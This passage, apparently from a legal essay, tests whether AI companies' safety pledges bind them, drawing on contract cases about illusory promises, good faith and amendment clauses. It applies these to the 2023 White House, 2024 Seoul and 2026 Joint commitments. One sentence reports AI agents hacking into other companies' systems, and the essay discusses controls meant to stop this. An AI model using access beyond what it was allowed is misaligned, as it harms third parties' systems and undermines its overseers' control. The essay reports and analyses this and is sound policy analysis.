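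In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Judge Cardozo agreed that Wood had not expressly promised to use reasonable efforts, but he inferred that promise from the agreement as a whole. Lady Duff-Gordon could not sell her endorsement through anyone else, and she would earn nothing unless Wood tried to find customers. The agreement also stated that Wood had a business suited to the work, and he had promised to report his receipts every month. Cardozo wrote that a written agreement may be "instinct with an obligation" even if the parties have expressed it badly. Three of the seven judges dissented.

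California's courts have used good faith to uphold contracts that let one side set a price. In *Perdue v. Crocker National Bank* (1985), a bank could set its own charge for cheques that customers lacked the money to cover. Customers argued that this made the contract illusory. The court held that it did not, because the bank had to set the charge in good faith, which gave judges a standard to apply.

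### When "sole discretion" prevails

Judges are much less willing to add such a limit when the contract would be valid without it. The leading California case concerns recordings that the singer Tom Waits made between 1972 and 1983. Third Story Music had sold the rights to businesses that became part of Warner Communications. Warner could market the recordings or "at our election refrain" from doing so, and it owed Third Story a share of whatever it earned from them.

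In 1993 a company affiliated with Third Story wanted to include four of the songs on a new album. Warner had no objection but would not finalise the deal unless Waits approved, and he refused. Third Story sued, claiming that Warner had not used its discretion in good faith when it left the decision to Waits, who Third Story suspected preferred to promote his later work.

In *Third Story Music, Inc. v. Waits* (1995), the California Court of Appeal called Warner's marketing clause "a textbook example of an illusory promise". The court said it would have implied a duty of good faith if Warner had given nothing else. But Warner had also guaranteed minimum payments, including $4,000 on signing under the 1972 agreement. Because those payments were enough to support the contract, the court applied the clause as written. It concluded that a court may override an express grant of discretion only in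 the "relatively rare instances" where the parties clearly meant to be bound and the contract would otherwise be unenforceable.

Oddly, this means that a company that promises only to act as it chooses may come under a duty of good faith, but can escape that duty by adding a modest fixed payment. The court defended this result by saying that Third Story had been free to reject the bargain and that judges should not improve it afterwards.

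Other claimants have lost for similar reasons. Lockheed, the aircraft manufacturer, promised employees $600 for each patented invention and said that it "may, but is not obligated to" pay a special award as well. Two employees who claimed a larger award lost. Business Law Today's *In Drafting Contracts, the Grant of Discretion Usually Wins the Day* describes a suit by the children of the songwriter Gilkyson, whose contracts left the use of his songs to Disney's sole discretion. Disney's music publisher let an affiliate use the songs without a licence fee. The court refused to imply a duty to use best efforts to earn royalties, though it did not have to decide whether Disney had acted in good faith.

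Even a company that pays what it owes must sometimes use its judgment honestly. The film director Sondra Locke had a development deal with Warner Bros., which Clint Eastwood had arranged in 1990 to settle her lawsuit against him. According to LexPlug's *Locke v. Warner Bros., Inc*, the California Court of Appeal held in 1997 that refusing to consider her proposals on their merits would breach the duty of good faith, whether or not the studio had made its payments. The studio could turn down projects it disliked, but only after considering them. In the Waits case, Warner had obtained the right to do nothing, and could use that right without forming an opinion of the songs.

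When a company writes in a safety clause that it will act "if we determine that a model is dangerous", it ties its action to a judgment about the model, and if the clause is part of a contract, it must make that judgment honestly. A company that will act "if we choose, in our sole discretion" can decline to act without judging whether the model is dangerous.

The duty of good faith also does not add commitments the parties left out. In *Avidity Partners v. State of California*, a lumber company's successor argued that an agreement with the state guaranteed a certain level of logging. The court found no such guarantee in the text and noted that the parties had rejected one in negotiations.

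These cases are discouraging for anyone who wants a court to strengthen a safety promise. In *Wood* and *Mattei*, the party with the discretion was willing to perform and wanted the contract enforced, so the implied duty did not hurt him. Someone suing over a safety promise would be asking the court to impose a duty on a company that did not want to act. Locke and the bank's customers persuaded courts to recognise such a duty, but Third Story did not.

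The claimant's contract would also usually look more like Third Story's than like Wood's. A hospital that pays for access to a model gets that access in return, so the contract is valid even if the safety clause commits the developer to nothing. A court following *Third Story* would therefore have no reason to read a good-faith limit into the words "sole discretion". Someone who has only read a public pledge has even less protection, because the duty of good faith applies between parties to a contract. She should assume that the company has kept all the freedom it reserved.

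### From "will" to "aim to"

The phrases in this table run roughly from the strongest to the weakest. The third column assumes that the phrase appears in a contract.

| Phrase | What the company has undertaken | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will" | The act itself | Not doing it |
| "We will use reasonable efforts to" | A serious attempt | Not trying, or giving up without good reason |
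| "We will, where appropriate," | The act, in suitable cases | Skipping it in a clearly suitable case |
| "We will, as we determine," | An honest decision, and whatever that decision requires | Deciding dishonestly, not deciding, or ignoring the decision |
| "We intend to" | Usually nothing beyond a statement of present plans | Usually nothing |
| "We aim to" | Usually nothing beyond a statement of a goal | Usually nothing |

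"Will" is strong only if nothing else in the document qualifies it. In Evans's warranty, the sentence "all claims will be paid up to the limits" set only a maximum. Elsewhere the company wrote "we will reimburse you", but only if it had accepted the claim.

Efforts clauses bind more firmly than their wording suggests. UC Davis School of Law's *The Unsettled Law of Best Efforts in California* discusses a 1936 case about an actor's manager who had promised his best efforts without saying what they would involve. The court held that the promise was definite enough. Both sides had known that the manager represented other actors, so he had to make a good-faith effort to serve this one well while meeting his other responsibilities. Beach likewise accepted in *Evans* that a promise to use "best endeavours" to achieve a stated object is a real constraint. The promisor does not guarantee success,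 but a court can examine what it did to try to achieve the object.

"Where appropriate" is harder to classify because it does not identify who decides. A court could ask what a reasonable developer would think appropriate, which would make the phrase stronger than "as we determine". It could also find the phrase as empty as "fair or just". A stated purpose helps, because if a company says it will restrict access "where appropriate to prevent the theft of the model", a judge can at least ask whether the restrictions served that purpose.

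The last two phrases may not be promises, because people can report a plan or a goal while remaining free to change it. The same words can still be a promise in some settings, for example if a buyer insists on an assurance before paying and the seller replies, "We intend to deliver on Friday." If the speaker never had the plan, the statement is false, which may matter outside contract law.

Friendly assurances are even weaker. An Australian landlord told its tenants that they would be "looked after at renewal time" if they signed new leases. vLex's *Landlord's promise to renew leases does not give rise to collateral contract* reports that the High Court refused to enforce the statement as a contract or through promissory estoppel.

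### One safety clause in five wordings

Suppose the hospital's contract with the developer includes a clause on testing for biological-weapons risk. The hospital has paid and the developer has agreed to be legally bound, so the only open question is how much the clause's wording requires the developer to do.

The developer might write, "We will not release a new model until outside experts have tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon." This is a real and strong promise, and releasing an untested model would break it. But the developer can still choose the experts and the method, as the directors could in *Thorby*, so it might choose a short, easy test. The hospital would need further terms to prevent that.

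"We will use reasonable efforts to have outside experts test each new model before release" is also a real promise. The developer could release an untested model without breaking the promise if every qualified laboratory had turned down the work. But it would be in breach if it had not asked any of them, like the home buyer who never applied for his loan.

A third version, "We will have outside experts test each new model that we determine poses a serious biological risk," is a real promise, but a narrow one. Under *Mattei*, the developer's opinion must be honest but may be mistaken. The developer would break the promise if its staff concluded that a model posed a serious risk and it released the model without outside testing. It would probably also break the promise if it avoided looking into the risk so that it never had to decide, since Locke's studio could not refuse to consider her projects.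 The hospital would need the developer's internal records to prove either breach.

A developer that writes, "We will carefully consider whether outside experts should test each new model," has promised only to think about outside testing. It would break that promise by giving the matter no thought, but it would keep it by discussing the idea seriously and deciding against a test. The clause is therefore illusory as a promise of outside testing.

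Finally, the developer might write, "We will have outside experts test each new model unless we decide, in our sole discretion, not to." The clause opens with "we will," as a firm promise would, but the testing commitment is illusory because nothing the developer does about testing could break it. The rest of the contract is valid without a good-faith limit on the developer's discretion, so the hospital could not expect a court to add one and would still have to pay for the model.

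## Third check: who can change or withdraw the commitment?

The hospital's strongest clause barred the developer from releasing a new model before outside experts had tested it for biological-weapons risk. Suppose the last page of the same contract says, "We may change any of these terms at any time by posting a new version on our website." The developer could then delete the testing clause and release an untested model the same day without breaking any term then in force, so testing is effectively optional.

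A firm promise becomes illusory when the company can change it instantly and without consequence, because the company can always remove a duty just before it falls due. Companies do revise their safety policies. Anthropic, for example, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times.

American courts have dealt with amendment clauses mostly in disputes about arbitration. As in Cheek's case, the customer or employee usually argues that she isn't bound by her promise to arbitrate because the company can cancel its own.

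### Changes that reach existing disputes

Blockbuster, a video rental chain, shared customers' online rental choices through Facebook's Beacon program, which showed them to the customers' friends. Cathryn Harris and other customers sued under a federal privacy statute that provides for $2,500 per violation. Blockbuster asked the court to send the case to arbitration because the customers had clicked a box accepting terms that required it.

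The same terms let Blockbuster change them "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice, and any change took effect as soon as the company posted it. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that the arbitration promise was illusory because nothing in the terms stopped Blockbuster from applying a new version to earlier disputes. Blockbuster had not tried to do this, but the judge ruled on what the clause allowed. Goldman described the wording as industry-standard in *Stop Saying "We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want"!* (2009), so many other companies had reason to worry about the ruling.

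A promise to announce changes may not be enough to save such a clause. John Carey, a former sales representative for the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness, sued over unpaid overtime. The staff handbook required arbitration, but the company could "revise, delete, and add to" it through official written notices. The company argued that a change would bind employees only after they received notice and accepted the change by continuing to work.

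In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected this argument. Nothing in the handbook addressed whether changes could be retroactive, and the court took this to mean that they could. The company could therefore abolish arbitration and apply the change to a case already in arbitration that it expected to lose. Even ten days' notice would not prevent this, and if an employee resigned in protest, the new rule might still apply to her old dispute.

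Halliburton, an energy services company, had avoided the problem by adding two sentences to its arbitration program. It demoted James Myers, a welding foreman who had worked there for about thirty years, and he sued for race and age discrimination. Myers argued that Halliburton's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could amend or end the program. But under the program's terms, no amendment applied to a dispute that Halliburton already knew about. The company could end the program only ten days after giving reasonable notice, and disputes that had arisen before then stayed in arbitration.

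The Texas Supreme Court's *In re Halliburton Company* (2002) held that these limits kept the promise from being illusory, so Myers had to arbitrate. Halliburton could still end the program for future disputes, but it could not wait to see how a particular dispute was going before choosing the rules.

Lawyers call such a limit a savings clause. Texas law does not require one in every arbitration agreement. Disputing's *Texas Supreme Court Holds Arbitration Agreement Does Not Require Savings Clause* covers a 2010 decision in favour of an employer called The Boot Jack. In *Carey*, the Fifth Circuit distinguished an earlier Texas case in which the employer had not expressly reserved a right to amend its arbitration agreement. A company that has not reserved this right has less need for a savings clause.

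### Where American courts divide

Maryland still follows *Cheek*, and a federal appeals court recently applied it to a credit card agreement. Continental Finance lends at high interest to people with poor credit. Two customers sued, claiming it charged far more than Maryland law allows, and Continental tried to send them to arbitration. Its agreement let it change any term "in our sole discretion, upon such notice to you as is required by law".

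In *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Continental's power to change the terms made the arbitration agreement illusory. Continental had promised only the notice that the law already required, and the agreement did not say that notice had to come before the change. In 2022 the company removed a term requiring it to advance arbitration fees, and its notice consisted of posting a new version of the agreement on its website.

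Judge Niemeyer dissented. He pointed out that customers could close their accounts if they disliked a change, and that the whole credit card industry works this way. The majority replied that Continental could also change the term that let customers close their accounts.

The judges contrasted Continental's clause with one that Maryland's highest court had upheld in 2006. That clause let the retailer Circuit City change its arbitration rules only on 31 December, after 30 days' written notice. Circuit City was therefore bound for the other 364 days of the year, which was enough to keep its promise from being illusory.

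North Carolina's courts are more lenient. Pamela Phillips opened an account with Charlotte Metro Credit Union in 2014 under an agreement that let the credit union change its terms. In January 2021 it emailed her links to new terms that required arbitration and barred class actions unless she opted out. She didn't, and in March she sued over overdraft charges. The North Carolina Supreme Court (2024) enforced the new terms in *Canteen v. Charlotte Metro Credit Union*. It held that the duty of good faith limits changes to subjects that the original agreement covered and the parties could reasonably have expected to change. The court considered this limit enough to keep the agreement from being illusory. Because the original agreement specified where customers must sue, the court treated arbitration as a change to a subject the agreement already covered.

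Campbell (2026), in *Pocket Arbitration!*, objects that choosing a court is very different from giving up the right to a jury. He also argues that good faith should have prevented the credit union from applying its new terms to claims that already existed. His criticism would matter even more for a safety contract. Testing is already a subject of the hospital's agreement, so a developer could weaken or delete the testing clause without going beyond the original subjects. The hospital would have to argue that removing a test just before it was due was itself bad faith.

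California's courts also rely on good faith. The car retailer CarMax could change its arbitration rules only once a year, after 30 days' notice. In *Casas v. Carmax Auto Superstores California* (2014), the California Court of Appeal said that even a clause allowing changes without advance notice would not make an arbitration agreement illusory, because the law implies a duty of good faith.

The customer's victories in Texas and Maryland are bad precedents for someone who wants to enforce a safety promise. Harris and Carey wanted the company's promise to be illusory so that they could go to court, whereas the hospital needs the developer's promise to be binding. It would prefer a court that reads limits into the amendment clause, as in California, to one that finds no promise at all.

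It is also uncertain how far the arbitration cases apply to other promises. The Fifth Circuit treated *Carey* as a rule about arbitration when a member of the same gym chain cited it to challenge her membership agreement. In *Johnson*, Judge Wynn wrote separately to explain that only the arbitration agreement had failed, because Maryland requires separate consideration for it. The rest of the credit card contract could still be valid, since Continental supplied a service in return for payment. The hospital's contract would probably survive for the same reason, even after the developer deleted the testing clause.

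### Ending a policy that was meant to last

A dispute at the telephone company Pacific Bell is closer to the case of a safety policy, because the company wrote a public-spirited commitment on its own and later found it inconvenient. In 1986 it told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared. It said it would keep this policy unless there was a change that would "materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement".

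The company warned managers in January 1990 that it might end the policy. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end on 1 April 1992, and it offered better pension benefits to those who stayed. Sixty former managers sued, though all but eight had signed away their claims. Pacific Bell chose not to argue that the change described in its policy had happened, and claimed that it could end the policy anyway.

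In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an employer can end an employment policy that has no definite duration, provided it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and leaves alone any benefits that employees have already earned, such as a pension. Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and given more than five months' notice. The federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling then accepted that the company had been entitled to end the policy.

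The managers had argued that the policy was illusory because the company could end it on its own. The majority answered that Pacific Bell had to obey the policy for as long as it lasted, so it could not keep the policy in place and ignore it when a manager's job disappeared. A promise that a company must keep until it gives proper notice is weaker than a permanent one, but it is not illusory.

Chief Justice George thought the majority had ignored the company's own words. Pacific Bell had told managers that the condition meant "a serious financial situation" and was not an "easy out". George would have held the company to its policy until that situation arose, but the majority considered the condition too uncertain to determine how long the policy would last. A developer that promises outside testing "for as long as the risk remains serious" might therefore be able to withdraw the promise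 on reasonable notice, even if the risk has not changed. A promise to test every model released before a stated date would be harder to end early.

Some states require employees' agreement to change such a promise. The California Supreme Court described an Arizona case, *Demasse v. ITT Corp.* (1999), in which a handbook said that the company would lay off its newest staff first. The company changed the rule and laid off longer-serving employees ten days after the change took effect. The Arizona court held that the company needed the employees' consent to the change, and that continuing to work did not count as consent. It feared that an employer could otherwise rewrite a promise and dismiss the employee on the same day.

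Arizona has since adopted a less demanding rule for consumer contracts. In *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union* (2023), its Supreme Court held that a business can change its standard terms if the original contract warned customers that it might, and they receive reasonable notice and a chance to refuse without losing the existing relationship. Customers who then stay beyond a reasonable period accept the change. The court took this rule from a draft of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, which the American Law Institute published in final form in 2024. Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler led the drafting, and their *Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025) still lists changes by one-sided notice among the field's controversial questions.

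### Four limits on the power to change

Four variables explain most of these results.

Advance notice keeps the old promise in force for a while and gives the other side time to react. In *Modifying At-Will Employment Contracts*, Arnow-Richman argues that courts should enforce changes to employees' terms only if the employer gave reasonable notice, because a worker's main bargaining power is often a credible threat to leave, which a sudden change takes away.

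Prospective effect means a change applies only to what happens after it takes effect, so a company cannot use it to erase a past breach. Protection of events already under way goes further by keeping the old terms for anything that began before the change, even if it is unfinished.

The last variable is whether someone other than the promisor must consent to a change. Courts often infer consent when people keep working or using a service, though they may have had little choice. Bar-Gill and Davis (2010), in *Empty Promises*, doubt that consumers' assent, review by judges or a seller's concern for its reputation gives enough protection. They propose independent "Change Approval Boards", which would be parties to consumer contracts and could refuse a seller's changes. Several boards would compete, and consumers could choose a stricter or more flexible one.

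| Variable | Likely result if the clause lacks it | Likely result if the clause includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Maryland courts may find the promise illusory; California courts may imply a good-faith limit instead | The promise binds until the notice period ends, but in Texas notice alone may not save an arbitration promise |
| Prospective effect only | The company may be able to excuse its own past breaches, which in Texas can make an arbitration promise illusory | The company remains liable for earlier breaches |
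| Protection of events under way | The company may be able to change the rules partway through | The old terms govern whatever has already begun |
| Consent of someone else | The promise is only as firm as the other three limits make it | The promise is real, because the company cannot remove it alone |

### A safety policy changed the day before release

Suppose the hospital's contract requires the developer to follow its published safety policy, "as we may amend it from time to time". The policy promises outside testing for biological-weapons risk before every release. The developer plans to release a model on 10 June, but the testers need another three weeks. On 9 June the developer posts a new policy without the testing promise, effective immediately. It releases the model the next day.

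If the contract puts no limits on amendments, the hospital's best argument is that the developer acted in bad faith. That argument might succeed in a state that reads good faith into amendment clauses. A court that followed *Third Story* might reject it, because the hospital's contract is valid even without a good-faith limit.

A requirement of 30 days' notice would keep the old policy in force until 9 July, so the release on 10 June would be a breach. The testers would also have time to finish. But the developer could cancel the test, wait until the notice period ended and then release the model untested. Even then, the hospital would have had a month to object or find another supplier.

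A rule that policy changes apply only prospectively would not help the hospital with this model, because the developer released it after the change. The rule would matter if the developer had also released an untested model in May, before the change. The new policy could not excuse that breach, and the hospital could still sue over it.

Protecting events already under way would help the hospital more. If the old policy covered every model whose training had begun before the change, the developer would have to finish the test no matter how long it waited. The contract would need to say when training begins, or the developer could argue that the June model was a new project. The old policy would not cover models whose training began after the change.

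If the contract required the hospital's consent, the new policy would not affect the contract until the hospital agreed. The contract could instead require approval from an outside safety board, which would be more practical for a developer with thousands of customers. But if the developer could dismiss the board's members whenever they refused, it would still control the decision.

Each of these limits must also apply to the amendment clause itself. Otherwise the developer could delete the notice period or the consent requirement on 8 June and the testing promise on 9 June. The credit card customers in *Johnson* faced the same problem, because the lender could change "any term", including their right to leave.

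These limits do not protect someone who has only read the policy online, because she has no contract with the developer. Unless a statute regulates revisions, the developer can replace the page whenever it likes without breaching any contract with her.

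## The checks applied to pledges signed with governments

Governments brokered the three best-known AI safety pledges: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026. The governments could have bargained for stronger terms, as a hospital buying access to a model can bargain for notice periods and a veto over changes, but each time they accepted promises that carry no penalty.

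None of the pledges that companies have signed with governments is likely to be a contract. The pledges differ in how much they require, because some of their sentences commit the companies to specific actions and others commit them to almost nothing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divide the eight commitments into three groups. The two on product safety are red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, and sharing information about risks. The two on security are guarding model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run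 the model, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The other four concern public trust and include labelling AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models can do.

The White House asked for these promises and is the obvious promisee, but it gave nothing in return. Its announcement that it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe" was not an offer to hold off regulating, and a few months later President Biden issued an executive order that imposed mandatory requirements.

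On the second check, several commitments would bind a company if they were in a contract. A company would break the first if it let no outsider red-team a covered model, and the fourth if it offered no reward for reporting flaws in its AI systems. In the seventh, "companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", to advancing privacy and to protecting children. This commitment is too vague to enforce rather than illusory, because the company has undertaken to do something for children but a court could not tell how much would be enough.

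The scope clause leaves companies more freedom than any of these verbs. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else already on the market. Suppose the best released model scores 80 on some measure of ability, and a weaker company replaces its own model, which scores 60, with one that scores 75. The July wording would not require that company to red-team the new model. The promise is still not illusory, because a company can avoid it only by never releasing a model that beats its rivals, which would be a great sacrifice. But the text gave no measure of "overall more powerful", so each company could decide whether its own model qualified.

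The White House closed part of this gap in September 2023, when the second group of companies signed. The new wording covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model, which would include the model that scores 75.

That revision came from the government, but the commitments still do poorly on the third check. The companies did not need a power to amend them, because they had stated only that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulation replaces them. The commitments have at least outlasted the administration that obtained them. Wang and colleagues point out that the government later rescinded Biden's executive order but did not undo the voluntary commitments.

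### Did the companies do what they promised?

To find out whether the signatories had kept their eight commitments, Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and applied these to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole group then settled any disagreements.

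The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced models. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the pledge changed companies' behaviour.

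Scores were lowest for the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits its other numbers. The commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. The five companies that scored met at most two indicators each, so together they earned no more than ten points, or 21%.

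The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but it was inflated because many of the companies made no audio or image models and so met the indicators without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Similarly, all 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

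The study measures what companies disclosed, which is all that most outsiders can check, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Only the sixth commitment required public reporting, and a company may protect its model weights well but have good reason not to describe how. Earning a point does not prove much either. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

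The scorers' disagreements bear more directly on the legal question, because a judge who had to apply the pledges would face the same ambiguous wording. Before discussion, the two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. They recommend that future pledges state both a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing.

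### Seoul: a promise not to build

The Seoul commitments contain the most demanding sentence in any of the three pledges. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes it: "In the extreme, organizations commit not to develop or deploy a model" if they cannot apply safeguards that keep the model's risks below certain thresholds. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

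The first check gives the same result as before. The companies announced what they would do, and no government promised them anything for it.

The sentence looks strong on the second check, because "commit not to" is a promise rather than a statement of good intentions. But its effect depends on the thresholds, which the companies agreed to set themselves at the point where a risk "would be deemed intolerable". In its summary of the outcomes, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that companies are expected to identify unacceptable risks together with other stakeholders and to justify the limits they choose. Outsiders may therefore advise on a threshold but cannot veto it.

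Suppose two companies sign the same promise but set different thresholds. The first sets its threshold at a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If its new model can do this and no safeguard works, releasing it would break the promise. The second company sets its threshold at a model that could make such a weapon with no human help, so it could release an identical model without breaking the promise.

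Until a company chose a threshold, its promise resembled the one made to Dr Pace, whose employer offered him a place in a share scheme that did not exist. Publishing a threshold makes the promise real, because an identifiable act would then break it. How firm the promise is depends on the threshold's wording. Outsiders could check a score on a named test, but a phrase such as "significant assistance" leaves the company to judge its own model. Even if the pledge were a contract, the company would probably only have to make that judgment honestly.

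Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned after the summit that companies could easily manipulate existing methods of evaluating models. They wanted regulators to have the power to demand access to models and block unsafe releases, as medicines regulators can.

On the third check, the signatories reserved considerable freedom by noting that, given the state of the science, their approaches "may evolve in the future". That wording does not require notice or prevent a company from raising a threshold when a model is about to cross it. A company could therefore comply by changing the threshold instead of the model, much as Blockbuster could have rewritten its arbitration terms during a dispute.

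The firmest promise the companies made at Seoul was a more modest one, to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Because the promise specified a document and a deadline, anyone could check whether a company had kept it.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The transparency commitment from Seoul had no such date, and this mattered within a year. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document where developers usually report a model's abilities and safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in April and added detail later that month.

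In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model at issue.

The two sides were largely arguing about different promises. Google's reply concerned testing, while the letter complained that Google had released the model before telling the public about the tests. The Seoul text made that delay much easier to defend. According to ITPro, the companies promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and they set no deadline. Even if a court allowed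 a reasonable time, one could fairly argue that a safety report is late once the public is using the model. Calling the release experimental doesn't rebut this, since an experimental model can also cause harm. But the parliamentarians had no contract with Google and could do little more than write an open letter.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The newest pledge followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. President Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026 and published the agreement on his social media site the same day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, instead call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after Trump's preferred term for AI.

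Trump signed the pledge alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of its wording. The pledge opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out four layers of control.

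| Step | What each company is to do | What would clearly break it | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking | Having no such controls | How strict "robust" controls are |
| Oversight of the controls | Empower an internal team to check that they work and that problems are fixed | Having no such team | The team's size and powers |
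| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Never engaging one | Which auditor, how often and with what access |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Having no such committee | What the committee does about a bad report |

On the first check, each of the six companies that signed the same page could say that it gave its promise in exchange for the other five. Promises given for one another are good consideration, as in the car sale. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other". The earlier pledges raise the same possibility, but less clearly.

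Suppose one signatory never hired an auditor and a rival signatory sued. The rival would have to show that it signed to obtain the other companies' promises, though it might equally have signed to please the President or reassure the public. It would also have to prove that the missing audit cost it money. A promise made by the government in exchange is even harder to find. Trump promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, but he said so at the launch of a government chatbot and did not make the promise conditional on anyone signing.

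Trump, who had just signed the agreement, also described it as "morally binding". The phrase resembles the seller's "on my honour only", and a judge would treat it as strong evidence that nobody expected the agreement to be enforced in court. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution", which suggests something weightier but still not a contract.

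The Joint Commitment does better on the second check than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Hiring an auditor and appointing a board committee are specific acts, and a company that did neither would have broken its promise. The clause on hacking also states a purpose, to stop models that would "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which makes the vague word "robust" somewhat more specific.

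The weak point is that the auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If it decides to test each model once for biological risk, with twenty easy questions, and does so every time, an honest auditor will have to report that the control operates as intended. An auditor of financial accounts checks them against accounting rules that the company did not write, but the Joint Commitment supplies no equivalent. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader point that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

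The agreement also has no deadline for any of the four steps. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it names no auditors. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the one-page agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board committee, and none of the four steps requires the company to show them to the government or the public, so outsiders might never learn that an audit had gone badly.

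On the third check, the document sets no duration for the four steps and no procedure for changing them. Its only sentence about the future is that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law. Even if a court treated the document as a contract, the court might still let a company withdraw on the same terms as Pacific Bell.

### Who would enforce it?

Trump promised to name someone within days to oversee the agreement, and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Reuters then reported that he was expected to make Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his adviser on AI. An adviser with the President's support could put real pressure on a company, but the Joint Commitment does not require any company to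 give the adviser an audit report or follow his advice.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. Asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading claims to consumers and so has the most obvious interest in whether companies keep public promises.

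The companies may supply the missing standard themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), published the day before the signing, described reported plans for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers. Such a body could write the rules that auditors use to test a company's controls. But FINRA has authority over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary body would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the accord as a whole, that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

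### A false comfort or a first draft?

Critics have objected to unenforceable pledges since the first one. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, welcomed the administration's efforts but told Common Dreams that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Wang and colleagues add that a pledge can itself do harm by giving the impression that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The same worry applies to the Joint Commitment because, according to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of its steps or had already promised them.

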